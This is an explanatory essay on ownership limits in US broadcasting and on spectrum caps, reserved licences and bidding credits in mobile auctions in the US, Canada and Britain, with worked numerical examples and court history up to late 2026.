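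The FCC gave several reasons for grandfathering, which means letting existing holdings continue under a new rule. The newspaper owners had a long record of good service, and nobody could guarantee that buyers would match it. High interest rates might leave those buyers too little money for local programmes. About three quarters of the newspaper and television combinations had local owners, and the FCC expected many of them to trade their stations with companies from elsewhere if required to give them up. The FCC also repeated its 1970 argument that owners unsure of keeping their stations would not invest in quality.

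These concerns are fair, but they apply to almost any established owner. In its 1970 renewal policy, the FCC had wanted to leave any restructuring of the industry to general rules. In 1975 it adopted such a rule but exempted nearly every existing owner, so opponents had to challenge those owners one by one at renewal.

An exempt owner could keep its newspaper and station but could not sell both to the same buyer, so the number of combinations would fall as owners died or left the business. A regulator can use this method to reduce concentration slowly without forcing sales. Until they sell, though, exempt owners have an advantage that no newcomer can acquire.

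### What the Supreme Court required

Newspaper and broadcasting associations challenged the rule as too strict, while the National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting and the Justice Department challenged it as too lenient. The D.C. Circuit agreed that it was too lenient. The court thought the FCC's own policy implied a presumption against every existing combination, and that breaking up combinations might do more good in large markets than in the 16 small ones. It ordered the FCC to extend the sales requirement to all owners who could not justify a waiver.

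The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in 1978 and upheld the whole rule without dissent. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, required very little proof from the FCC. The agency had not found that newspaper owners served the public badly or that their stations and papers expressed the same views. It considered the studies inconclusive and had adopted the ban because "even a small gain in diversity" was worth pursuing.

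The Court found this sufficient because diversity is hard to define, measuring it would require the government to judge the quality of what people publish, and abuses by common owners are difficult to document. The FCC could therefore rely on its experience to conclude that a newspaper and a station with one owner would differ less than two rivals would.

The Court was equally deferential about grandfathering. The FCC did not need complete factual support for its prediction about whether new owners would provide worse service. It could apply a new policy to future licences first, and require sales only where a local monopoly made them most urgent. The decision left the FCC free to tighten or loosen its limits later, and it would need only a reasonable explanation to do so.

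The associations also argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, because the government may not restrict some speakers to give others a louder voice. The Court replied that broadcasting differs from printing because frequencies are scarce. The government therefore has to choose among applicants, and it may do so in a way that spreads ownership. A newspaper owner did not have to give up publishing to get a licence, since it could own a station in another city. The FCC had not singled out newspapers either, because it already imposed similar limits on owners of radio and television stations.

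This answer depended on frequencies being scarce and on the rule being content-neutral. The Court repeated an earlier warning that the issue would be "wholly different" if the FCC chose applicants for their political, economic or social views. It also acknowledged that similar regulation of print media might not be permissible.

### Ownership and variety

Some of the evidence before the FCC in 1975 favoured common ownership of newspapers and television stations. In the agency's own study of annual programming reports for 1973, television stations owned by local newspapers devoted a larger share of their time to several categories of local programmes than other stations did. The FCC described this advantage as "undramatic" but statistically significant.

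The study is evidence against assuming that an independent owner provides more local coverage. However, it measured hours of coverage, and a station can broadcast more local news than its rivals while taking the same position as its owner's newspaper on every local dispute. It also doesn't show why the stations differed. Many of the newspaper owners were broadcasting pioneers with established traditions of service, so a new newspaper owner might not have done as well.

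In 1984 the FCC went further and claimed new evidence that group ownership could increase the diversity of viewpoints. In music formats, fewer owners might offer more variety. Suppose a town has three radio stations, and 80 per cent of listeners want pop while 20 per cent want jazz. If each station has a different owner and all three play pop, each gets about 27 per cent of the audience, so none will switch to jazz for 20 per cent. A single owner of all three can serve every pop listener with one station and gain the other 20 per cent by playing jazz on the second.

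The town gets a new format, but one owner now chooses the news on all three stations. Concentration has increased diversity if a regulator counts formats, but reduced it if the regulator counts independent newsrooms. The example assumes that the owner wants the largest possible audience. If running a jazz station costs more than the extra listeners bring in, the owner may broadcast pop on all three from one studio.

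### Attribution and contracts between stations

A station counted towards a company's national television cap if the company had a "cognizable interest" in it, which under the attribution rules generally meant a voting stake of at least 5 per cent.

Suppose a company's stations reach 30 per cent of households, and it also owns 6 per cent of the voting shares in a second company, whose stations reach another 8 per cent. It applies to buy a station in a new market containing 3 per cent of households. The 6 per cent stake is large enough to count, so the second company's entire reach is added to the applicant's, for a total of 30 + 8 + 3 = 41 per cent. Under a 39 per cent cap, the applicant needs a waiver. If it held only 4 per cent of the second company, the total would be 33 per cent and it would not need one. A small change in a minority stake can therefore determine whether a waiver is needed,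 even if the investor has as little influence at 6 per cent as at 4.

Contracts can have a similar effect without any shareholding. Under a joint sales agreement, one station sells advertising time on another. The owner of a city's second-ranked station might be unable to buy the third-ranked one, but could offer to sell all of that station's advertising time in return for part of the revenue. The two stations would still have separate owners, but advertisers would negotiate with only one of them.

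For a time the FCC counted such agreements between television stations towards its ownership limits. It repealed that rule, along with the newspaper ban, in *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018), an order adopted in 2017. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit set the order aside in 2019, and the old rules returned, as Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates 2016 Quadrennial Media Ownership Rules* describes. The Supreme Court reversed the Third Circuit in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), and the FCC's staff put the repeals back into effect.

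A contract between two stations could therefore count as ownership, then not count, then count again, and finally not count, even though its terms stayed the same. This removed much of the certainty that fixed rules were supposed to provide.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

The 1996 Act raised the national television cap from 25 to 35 per cent of households and removed the limit on the number of television stations a company could own. It also abolished the national ceiling on radio ownership.

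Until 1996, a company could generally own no more than 20 AM and 20 FM stations. It could also hold non-controlling stakes in three more of each if small businesses or members of minorities controlled them. After that, only local limits remained. In the largest markets, these allow up to eight stations, with no more than five on the same band (AM or FM), according to Lerman Senter's *TV "Top Four" Prohibition Struck Down; Other Media Ownership Rules Remain Intact*. A company with eight stations in each of ten such markets would own 80, twice the old national total, and could still expand into other cities. The local limits would not prevent this, because each protects only the choice of owners within one market.

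In 2026 the FCC called its experience without the national radio cap "positive" and cited it as a precedent for television. The agency was judging its own policy, and it needed a precedent to support its order. The local limits have so far kept one company from buying every station in a large city, but they don't limit one owner's influence across the country, which was also a concern of the old national rules.

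### Periodic review

The 1996 Act also required the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years and decide whether they were still "necessary in the public interest as a result of competition". An agency can normally keep an old rule without justifying it again, but under the Act a rule's opponents could go to court to challenge the FCC's decision to keep it.

In the review it began in 1998, the FCC kept the 35 per cent television cap so that it could observe how the industry developed. The D.C. Circuit sent that decision back in 2002 because the agency had not shown that the cap advanced competition, diversity or local service. The FCC had argued that Congress had chosen the number, but the court answered that 35 per cent was only the "starting point" for further review, and that Congress could have written the cap into the statute if it had wanted to fix it at that level.

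In 2003 the FCC concluded that it no longer needed a national cap for competition or diversity, but still needed one to protect affiliates, the stations that carry a network's programmes but belong to other companies. If a network could reach the whole country through its own stations, affiliates would have little power to refuse its programmes in favour of ones that suited their communities better. The FCC raised the cap to 45 per cent. In 2004 Congress directed it to set the cap at 39 per cent, changed the review cycle to four years, and excluded the cap from the review.

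The cap excluded from review lasted 22 years. The limit of seven television stations, which the FCC adopted before any review was mandatory, had lasted 30 years. The 35 per cent cap, which was subject to review throughout, lasted only eight years, and a court ruled against it in the sixth. The review requirement can't explain the whole difference, because other things also changed over these decades, especially the number of ways to watch video. But it gave opponents regular opportunities to challenge a rule that they needed to defeat only once.

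Local television limits followed the same course. Since 1999 the FCC had generally prohibited one company from owning two of the four highest-rated stations in a market. In December 2023, when it finished the review due in 2018, the FCC kept this top-four rule and extended it to low-power stations and to the extra channels that digital stations can carry. Without the extension, a company could have moved a leading network's programmes to one of these and controlled two top-four channels without buying a second full station.

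In July 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down both the rule and the extension in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri v. FCC* but let the local radio limits stand. Bloomberg Law's *Eighth Circuit Nixes Some FCC Broadcast Station Ownership Rules* (2025) reports that the court found many of the FCC's justifications for the rule outdated and contrary to the evidence. The court was less willing to accept uncertain evidence than the Supreme Court had been in 1978. Lerman Senter, a communications law firm, connects the case to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which reduced the deference courts owe to agencies.

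The Eighth Circuit also held that the review provision is deregulatory, so the FCC can't use a periodic review to add burdensome rules. *Federal Court Vacates Portions of Local Television Ownership Rule* points out that this will affect every future review. The FCC can use these reviews to relax a limit, but it will need some other procedure to close any new loophole that companies find. If a limit is only ever loosened, it will eventually stop restraining companies.

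### Nexstar and the end of the national cap

Within weeks of *Zimmer*, Nexstar, one of the largest owners of local television stations, announced a $6.2 billion purchase of its rival Tegna. The FCC's Media Bureau approved the deal in March 2026 and waived the national cap. According to TV Technology's *FCC Approves Nexstar’s Acquisition of Tegna*, the combined company would have 265 stations and cover about 80 per cent of households, roughly double the cap. TAG24's *Trump's FCC approves expansion of Nexstar television empire with Tegna purchase* gives a reach of 54.5 per cent, which probably includes the UHF discount and is still above the cap.

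Nexstar agreed to sell six stations, invest in local news and take steps to keep the merger from raising pay-television bills. These promises partly replaced the ceiling with conduct conditions. Commissioner Anna Gomez objected that the agency's staff had approved such a large deal without a public vote by the full Commission.

A licensing agency's waiver does not settle whether a merger is lawful. In July, the D.C. Circuit dismissed opponents' appeals of the FCC's approval of the Nexstar-Tegna merger (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*). Antitrust law was a greater obstacle. Eight state attorneys general had sued to block the merger, and by August a federal judge had removed Nexstar executives from Tegna's board while an antitrust case continued, according to headlines accompanying Hearn's *FCC Lifts 39% Cap*.

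On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted two to one to repeal the cap itself. It argued that limiting the stations networks can own no longer protects affiliates, because networks can now reach viewers through streaming, and that larger station groups would have more leverage against the networks. Chairman Brendan Carr also warned that local television could decline as local newspapers have. Cable and satellite companies had opposed repeal because larger groups could charge them more to carry their stations, and subscribers would bear the cost.

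The FCC stressed that it would still examine each merger and could refuse those that did not serve the public interest. Companies below the cap were never guaranteed approval, but a company above it had needed a special reason for an exception and will now face the same open-ended test as everyone else. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) cites an expert who feared that the change would allow Carr, the FCC chairman, to shake down broadcasters. Any agency has more room to bargain over a company's behaviour when no fixed rule decides the case, which is a serious disadvantage of case-by-case review when the agency regulates news organisations.

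It is uncertain whether the FCC had the power to repeal the cap. The agency argues that Congress told it to modify its rules, and that the power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026), Gomez maintains that Congress set the limit and only Congress can change it. The D.C. Circuit's 2002 reasoning supports the FCC, but that case concerned a cap that Congress had told the agency to keep reviewing. In 2004 Congress chose a new number and exempted it from that review. This may have barred the FCC from changing the cap, or only ended its duty to revisit it.

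In November, unions and non-profit groups asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge, according to TV Technology's *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. Two groups representing cable and satellite interests filed their own challenges in the D.C. Circuit, according to Jacobson's *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (1 December 2026). The FCC had also scheduled a vote on radio ownership limits for 17 December. Unless a court intervenes, the repeal of the television cap takes effect on 11 January 2027.

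## Mobile spectrum: caps on incumbents and licences reserved for entrants

A mobile phone company needs spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry calls and data between phones and masts. Governments license it in blocks measured in megahertz (MHz), and a carrier with more MHz can handle more traffic. The FCC compared applicants' existing holdings in the broadcast hearings, but it has sold US mobile licences by auction since 1994. To limit concentration in an auction, it has to restrict who may bid or how much a bidder may hold, or give some bidders a discount.

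### Paying to keep a rival out

An auction normally gives a licence to the firm that expects to earn the most from it, which is often the firm that can offer the best service at the lowest cost. In advice to the FCC, the Department of Justice (2013) explained why an auction can fail to select that firm in a concentrated market. An incumbent will pay for the value of using a licence ("use value") and for the value of keeping it from a competitor ("foreclosure value"), but only the use benefits its customers.

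Suppose two entrants could each earn 100 from a new licence, while the incumbent could earn 80. If an entrant wins, competition will cost the incumbent 50 on its existing business, so the incumbent will bid up to 130. The entrants drop out at 100, and the incumbent wins at about that price. It loses 20 on the licence but avoids losing 50 on its existing business. The licence goes to a firm that earns less from it than either entrant would, and the incumbent's customers keep paying the old prices.

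Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson (2007) explain in *The 700 MHz Spectrum Auction* that a monopolist wins whenever the entrant's advantage in using the licence (here 20) is smaller than the profit the monopolist would lose to competition (here 50). If the monopolist stood to lose only 15, it would stop bidding at 95 and the entrant would win. An unrestricted auction is therefore most likely to keep the licence from an entrant that would use it better where the incumbent has the most profit to protect.

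The incentive also grows with the incumbent's holdings, according to a model in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011). An incumbent with *M* licences earns π₁ on each if it remains a monopolist and π₂ on each if a second firm enters. If it wins one more licence, it keeps the entrant out and earns (*M* + 1)π₁. If it loses, it earns *M*π₂. It will therefore pay up to (*M* + 1)π₁ − *M*π₂, while an entrant will pay at most π₂. If π₁ is 10 and π₂ is 6, an incumbent with one licence will bid up to 14 and an incumbent with four will bid up to 26, while the entrant will bid no more than 6 in either case. This result directly supports basing a limit on what the bidder already holds.

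A regulator can respond by reserving the licence for entrants or by offering them a bidding credit, a discount like the one for newcomers in the broadcast auctions. With a 20 per cent credit, an entrant pays only four fifths of its bid, so one that can afford 100 can bid up to 125. The table applies these rules to the first example.

| Auction rule | Highest each side will bid | Winner | Government receives |
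|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Incumbent 130, entrants 100 | Incumbent | 100 |
| Licence reserved for entrants | Entrants 100 | Entrant | 100 |
| 20 per cent credit for entrants | Incumbent 130, entrants 125 | Incumbent | 125 |
| 25 per cent credit for entrants | Incumbent 130, entrants 133 | Entrant | 100 |

None of these rules costs the government money, and the smaller credit earns it an extra 25 without changing the winner. But the result depends on having two entrants, because with only one, a reserved licence would sell for the minimum price. An unrestricted auction can also fail to attract bids, because bids are expensive to prepare and entrants that expect to lose may stay away.

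Nobody can observe how much of an incumbent's bid is meant to exclude a rival, which weakens the foreclosure argument. An incumbent that bids 130 may be paying 50 to exclude a rival, or it may have a crowded network and expect to earn 130 from serving its own customers. Incumbents also often have lower costs, since they can add new frequencies to existing masts. If the incumbent's use value were 120, a reserved licence would sacrifice 20 of value, and the regulator would need to show that customers gained more than that from competition.

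The Department of Justice presumed that rivals would make better use of new licences unless there was compelling evidence that the largest carriers were using their existing spectrum efficiently and still running short. Marx (2013), in a study that Verizon published, replied that Verizon and AT&T's pricing plans suggested they were short of capacity, which made foreclosure unlikely. She also noted that Sprint and T-Mobile had passed up chances to buy low-frequency spectrum from other holders. The Phoenix Center also denied that foreclosure value was a sufficient reason to favour smaller carriers.

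Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson point to a January 2001 auction in which Verizon and AT&T won all three licences on offer in New York City for over $2 billion each. Both already had spectrum there, while Cingular, which had none, won nothing. The result fits the foreclosure theory, but New York is also where an established carrier would most need extra capacity.

### The American spectrum cap, 1994 to 2003

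The FCC adopted a spectrum cap in 1994, shortly before it auctioned new licences for personal communications services (PCS), a digital alternative to the existing cellular networks. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), no carrier could hold more than 45 MHz of mobile spectrum in any area. The agency wanted to stop carriers from buying up spectrum and leaving it idle to keep prices high. As with its broadcast ceilings, it also valued the certainty of a fixed number.

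Such a cap sets a minimum number of competitors. If a city has 180 MHz of mobile spectrum, a 45 MHz cap ensures that at least four carriers share it. With a 55 MHz cap, three carriers could hold 165 MHz and leave only 15 MHz for a fourth.

In the PCS auctions, the cap worked much like a set-aside because it kept cellular carriers from buying the largest new licences in their home areas. A carrier already had 25 MHz there, so adding a 30 MHz licence would have put it over the cap, at 55 MHz. It could still expand by buying the same kind of licence in a neighbouring area where it had no spectrum.

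The FCC loosened the rule in 1999. It raised the limit to 55 MHz in rural areas, where it doubted there were enough customers to support many networks, and stopped counting stakes of up to 40 per cent held by passive institutional investors. Like the broadcast ownership rules, the cap was subject to review every two years.

In November 2001 the FCC voted three to one to end the cap. The FCC (2001) immediately raised the limit to 55 MHz in all markets and scheduled the cap to end on 1 January 2003. It reasoned that the mobile market was growing, competitive and innovative, and that case-by-case merger review and special rules for particular auctions would be sufficient and less burdensome. Nancy Victory, who headed the executive branch's telecommunications agency, had also urged prompt repeal.

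Commissioner Michael Copps dissented, recalling that almost every wireless executive had told him the cap helped the industry succeed (*Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, Copps, 2001). Some of the competition that the majority treated as proof that the cap was no longer necessary may have existed because of the cap. The cap was restraining large carriers by then. *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were at or near the 45 MHz limit in several markets.

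Consolidation followed quickly. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint then merged with Nextel, reducing the number of national carriers from six to four. By the end of 2005, according to Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson, the industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index was above 2,700. They also describe pressures to merge that were unrelated to the cap. Customers wanted national coverage without roaming charges, and regional carriers had begun merging before 2003 to provide it. The cap did not guarantee six national carriers, but it made large mergers harder by forcing the partners to sell spectrum wherever their combined holdings exceeded it.

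### A case-by-case screen

The FCC replaced the cap with a screen, a level of holdings above which it looks more closely at a purchase. The FCC's *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (2014) set the screen at roughly one third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service in an area. The agency then counted 580.5 MHz as suitable, which put the screen at about 194 MHz. A carrier going from 180 to 200 MHz could expect a detailed review, but the FCC could still approve the purchase. Under the old cap, a carrier above the limit had to sell some of its holdings or obtain a waiver.

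A spectrum screen can take account of which frequencies a carrier holds as well as how much spectrum it has in total. Low-frequency signals travel further and pass through walls more easily, so a carrier needs fewer masts. Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson estimated that a network at 700 MHz needs about a tenth as many sites as one at 2,500 MHz to cover the same area. Two carriers with 100 MHz each may therefore have very different costs. By 2014 Verizon and AT&T held over 90 per cent of the original cellular frequencies and about 72 per cent of the 700 MHz band. The FCC decided to count a purchase more heavily against the buyer if it added to a large low-frequency holding.

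Case-by-case review depends on the government's willingness to refuse a deal. In 2011 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile, and the companies abandoned the deal. The department later reported that T-Mobile then offered cheaper plans without a subsidised handset to win customers from AT&T, which is evidence that a smaller national carrier can affect what its rivals' customers are offered. However, the screen did not stop Verizon and AT&T's combined share of subscribers from rising from 51 per cent in 2004 to 68 per cent at the end of 2013.

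### The reserve in the 2016–17 auction

In the incentive auction, the FCC would pay television stations to give up frequencies around 600 MHz and would sell those frequencies to mobile carriers. It expected this to be the last large sale of unused low-frequency spectrum for years. In each area, it also reserved up to 30 MHz for bidders that did not already have a large share of the low-frequency spectrum there. Verizon and AT&T could bid freely for the rest.

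The reserve would begin only when bids were high enough to meet the auction's revenue targets, including the cost of paying the broadcasters. Otherwise the smaller carriers might have bought cheap spectrum while their larger rivals bore most of that cost. T-Mobile wanted the reserve to start earlier and to cover 40 MHz, so that two carriers could each get 20 MHz, but the FCC refused in 2015. In a statement published by the FCC, one commissioner objected to any reserve, arguing that it would skew the auction and reduce revenue for the public.

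To keep the reserved licences from passing straight to the largest carriers, the FCC (2014) restricted resale of 600 MHz licences for six years after the auction. That was twice the holding period it had once applied to broadcast stations.

The auction ended in 2017 and raised about $19.8 billion. T-Mobile spent $8 billion and won the most spectrum, and the satellite television company DISH spent $6.2 billion. AT&T spent less than $1 billion and Verizon won nothing. The smaller carriers won spectrum, as the FCC had wanted. But Verizon and AT&T showed little interest even in the unreserved licences, so it is doubtful that they would have bought everything without the reserve.

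Later mergers and sales changed the result. T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, and the Justice Department's settlement relied on DISH to become the fourth national carrier. DISH built a network but attracted few customers. In 2025 the FCC began to examine whether DISH's parent company, EchoStar, had met its obligations to use its spectrum. That August EchoStar agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion, including 600 MHz licences DISH had bought in the incentive auction. The six-year restriction had expired in 2023.

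EchoStar also agreed to sell other frequencies to SpaceX, in deals worth about $17 billion in September and $2.6 billion in November, for satellite service to ordinary phones. The two buyers have opposite effects on concentration, because AT&T is one of the carriers the reserve was meant to restrain, while SpaceX had no ground-based mobile network and could become a new kind of competitor. A regulator that reviews each sale can treat such buyers differently, which is not possible under a transfer restriction that simply expires after six years.

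### The C block and NextWave

The FCC had tried a stricter set-aside in 1996, when it reserved a 30 MHz block of PCS licences, the C block, for small businesses. According to a later Department of Justice court brief, Congress had worried that auctions would favour established companies with steady revenue. It had told the FCC to consider letting winners pay over time. To qualify, a bidder needed annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million. Winners paid 10 per cent at the start and the rest over ten years. The government financed 90 per cent of Omnipoint's winning bid at 7 per cent interest, according to Judge Henderson's opinion in a case about the company.

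These terms encouraged high bids. Suppose a company bids 100 and pays 10 up front. If the licence is later worth 150, the company pays the balance and keeps the gain. If the value falls to 40, it can stop paying and lose little more than its deposit. Because the bidder risks much less than the price it offers, it can base its bid on the most optimistic forecast.

Winning bids came to about $10 billion, roughly three quarters of it from the four largest bidders. The three largest went bankrupt, and the fourth never made its down payment. NextWave, the largest, had won 63 licences for $4.74 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

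The FCC cancelled NextWave's licences and resold them in the January 2001 auction, in which Verizon and AT&T did well in New York. But NextWave argued that bankruptcy law barred the agency from revoking a licence over an unpaid debt. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2001, and the Supreme Court affirmed 8–1 in January 2003. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, asked why the government alone should be unable to repossess what it had sold when the buyer stopped paying, according to Urgent Communications' *NextWave wins FCC court battle*.

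NextWave settled with the FCC in 2004 and returned three quarters of its licences, which the agency auctioned in 2005. Verizon paid $3 billion for the licences NextWave had kept. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues conclude that the policy largely failed to bring small businesses into the market, and that the public went almost ten years without the benefit of most of the C block.

The failure is strong evidence against selling licences on credit but weaker evidence against reserving them for entrants. Omnipoint, which bought under the same rules, built a working network and later became part of what is now T-Mobile. If the FCC had demanded full payment up front, the reserved licences would probably have sold for less and gone to companies that could afford to use them. The FCC was also both regulator and lender, so the courts treated its attempt to recover a licence as an attempt to collect a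 debt.

### Canada's reserved licences of 2008

Canada had three national carriers, Bell, Rogers and Telus, which controlled about 94 per cent of the market. The government thought weak competition had led to higher prices and lower use of mobile phones than in the United States. In response, it reserved 40 of the 105 MHz offered in its 2008 auction for companies with less than 10 per cent of national revenue, as Hyndman and Parmeter (2011) describe in *Efficiency or Competition?*. Existing regional carriers could therefore buy reserved licences too. The auction lasted 331 rounds and raised C$4.25 billion, nearly three times what the government had expected.

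For five years, winners could not transfer reserved licences to the three national carriers. The table shows what happened to the six main new competitors, including after the restriction ended.

| Entrant | What it built | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind Mobile | Networks in Toronto and other large cities | Shaw bought it in 2016 and renamed it Freedom Mobile; Videotron bought Freedom in 2023 |
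| Mobilicity | Networks in several of the same cities | It sought protection from creditors in 2013; Rogers bought it in 2015 |
| Public Mobile | Networks in Toronto and Montreal | Telus bought it in 2013 |
| Videotron | A network in Quebec | It survived, and expanded to other provinces when it bought Freedom |
| Shaw | None with its 2008 licences | It abandoned its plans in 2011 and sold the spectrum to Rogers; Rogers bought the whole company in 2023 |
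| Eastlink | A network in Atlantic Canada | It survived as a regional carrier |

The policy seemed to succeed at first. Wind had over 250,000 customers by early 2011, and Hyndman and Parmeter cite a newspaper's projection that the new companies would win up to a third of new subscribers in one quarter. Wind, Mobilicity and Public Mobile all advertised lower prices and simpler terms than the national carriers. But building a network is expensive, and the three companies competed for the same budget-conscious customers in the same cities.

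The transfer restriction mattered most in 2013, when Telus offered to buy Mobilicity. The government refused because the five years had not passed. Blocking the sale did not make Mobilicity profitable, and within months it was in creditor protection. The restriction did not cover Public Mobile's licences, which came from a block that had been open to everyone, so Telus was able to buy that company the same year.

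The government also announced in 2013 that it would examine later spectrum transfers for excessive concentration, including those after the five years ended. This gave it some influence when Rogers bought Mobilicity in 2015, and part of the spectrum went to Wind. When Rogers bought Shaw, the sale of Freedom to Videotron kept a fourth competitor in the largest provinces. Videotron and Eastlink, the two entrants that survived on their own, were cable companies with existing customers, local brands and other income. Reserving licences worked better for companies with substantial related assets than for those that started with almost none, which is a problem for any policy that favours the applicant who owns least.

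### Britain's fifth licence

In 2000 Britain, which had four mobile carriers, auctioned five licences for third-generation (3G) service. It limited each bidder to one licence and reserved one of the five for an entrant. A Canadian company, TIW, won the reserved licence for about £4.4 billion, and its partner Hutchison Whampoa took over the business. Hutchison had founded Orange, one of the four carriers, but had sold it the year before the auction. Hutchison launched the new network in 2003 under the name Three.

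The number of licences affected the auction as well as later competition. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues compare Britain with the Netherlands, which sold five licences in a market that already had five carriers. Potential entrants there had little chance, and bidding was weaker. In Switzerland, which had four licences and four incumbents, potential entrants partnered with incumbents before the auction, and prices were extremely low.

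A new licence does not ensure that a market can support the extra company. Germany and Austria each had six 3G licence holders, but only four operators survived in each country. Britain's five operators became four in 2010 when Orange and T-Mobile merged, although Three remained independent. In 2016 the European Commission blocked Three's attempt to buy O2, a deal that would have left three networks.

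Vodafone and Three proposed merging their British businesses in 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority provisionally found that the merger would raise prices for tens of millions of customers. It approved the deal in December 2024 after the companies made binding commitments to invest heavily in their network, limit prices on some tariffs for three years, and offer set terms to smaller companies that rent network capacity. The merger took effect at the end of May 2025, with Vodafone holding 51 per cent of the combined business.

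The reserved licence produced a competitor that stayed independent for 22 years after launch, far longer than most of the Canadian entrants. Its owner was well funded and had run a British mobile network before. The authority eventually accepted conduct conditions instead of preserving the fourth network, reasoning that two carriers with limited funds would invest more if they merged. The price limits expire long before the investment programme ends, and after that customers will depend on competition among the three remaining networks.

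### Discounts claimed through affiliates

Bidding credits avoid one problem with set-asides, because a large company can still win if a licence is worth much more to it. But they give that company a reason to bid through a small one. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent credit made the incumbent pay 125. If the incumbent sets up an affiliate that qualifies for the credit, the affiliate can win at 125 and pay only 100. The incumbent then buys the licence from the affiliate or contracts to use all of its capacity, so the credit does not promote competition.

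An incumbent can use the same method to get around a set-aside. Hyndman and Parmeter summarise a 2008 study by Cramton, Ingraham and Singer of the 2001 auction in which the FCC resold NextWave's licences. An incumbent that was barred from bidding for the reserved licences bid through a front company. It won more spectrum at lower prices than it could have in its own name, and it raised the prices that genuine small bidders paid.

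The largest dispute over credits followed the AWS-3 auction, which ended in January 2015. Bidders with average annual revenue of no more than $15 million could claim a 25 per cent credit. Two newly formed companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won licences for about $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in credits. DISH, with revenue of around $14 billion a year, had provided nearly all the money and owned 85 per cent of each company, although other people formally controlled them.

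In August 2015 the FCC examined the contracts as well as the shareholdings. The contracts gave DISH so much power over the two companies' plans, spending and bidding that the agency attributed DISH's revenue to both and denied them the credits. The companies paid full price for some licences and gave up others. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding of control but held that the companies should have a chance to change the contracts. The FCC found the revised contracts inadequate in 2020, and the court agreed in 2022, more than seven years after the auction.

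This abuse differed from the incumbent's use of a front in the 2001 auction, because DISH had no mobile network in 2015 and was itself a potential entrant. The credits might even have increased competition among carriers, though at the expense of taxpayers and of the small businesses that lost to a company backed by DISH's money. The FCC had based the discount on company size, although basing it on new entry would have better served the goal of competition. For the incentive auction, it capped each small business's credits at $150 million, which ruled out a repeat on this scale even if its rules on control failed again.

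### What restrictions cost, and what they achieved

Hyndman and Parmeter estimated the cost of Canada's 2008 set-aside from the auction results. They assumed that no two winners could have increased their combined value by swapping licences, and used the pattern of winning bids to infer how much bidders valued wide coverage and large amounts of spectrum. They calculated that if the three national carriers had won everything, the total value to bidders would have been 6.7 to 11.1 per cent higher than in the actual auction, a difference of up to C$471 million.

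The authors could not measure the benefit to customers, but they compared the loss with possible savings on phone bills. Canadians had about 18.6 million mobile phones in 2006. If the entrants lowered the average bill by C$1 a month, customers would save about C$223 million a year and recover the loss in just over two years. The estimated loss may overstate the true cost, because it measures what spectrum was worth to bidders, which can include the value of excluding a rival. Adding measures of competition to the model had little effect.

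Dippon's *Regulatory Policy Goals and Spectrum Auction Design*, a report for Telus, was more critical of the set-aside. He found that revenue from the same auction was 138 per cent above the average predicted value and mainly blamed the set-aside. Reserving 44 per cent of the main band left the national carriers competing for less spectrum and allowed others to buy reserved licences for their resale value. Dippon compared revenue with a forecast, while Hyndman and Parmeter compared it with an auction without the set-aside, so both can be right about revenue. High bids by incumbents don't necessarily benefit the public if they mainly reflect an artificial shortage.

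A later Canadian auction shows how large the discount for entrants can be. In a 2015 statement, an FCC commissioner who opposed set-asides pointed out that reserved licences in Canada's AWS-3 auction had sold for $0.11 per MHz for each person covered, compared with $3.02 for unreserved ones. The difference overstates the revenue Canada lost, because without the reserve the national carriers would have had more spectrum to buy and would have paid less than $3.02 for it. But a price of about 4 per cent of the unreserved price is still a large subsidy to companies that may later sell the licences for closer to full value.

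Bidding credits can have a much smaller effect than their headline rate suggests. In one early FCC auction, small businesses could claim 25 per cent off certain paging licences. According to Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, they bid so hard against each other that, even after the discount, they paid slightly more than buyers of similar licences without it, so the government lost nothing. The same economists thought small-business credits had no major impact on competition across American auctions as a whole. The consultancy Analysis Group went further and found that restrictive auction rules in general had failed to achieve their goals and had often delayed the use of new spectrum.

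Evidence on consumer prices is more limited. Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson show that average monthly bills in the United States, adjusted for inflation, fell during the 1990s and rose after 1999. They take the rise as a sign of weak competition. But the spectrum cap remained in force until 2003, so its removal cannot have caused the increase, and the price per minute kept falling as people used their phones more. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues cite stronger evidence that releasing more spectrum lowers prices, and consider this the most important thing a government can do for competition. A larger supply leaves more for entrants to buy and makes it more expensive for an incumbent to keep them out.

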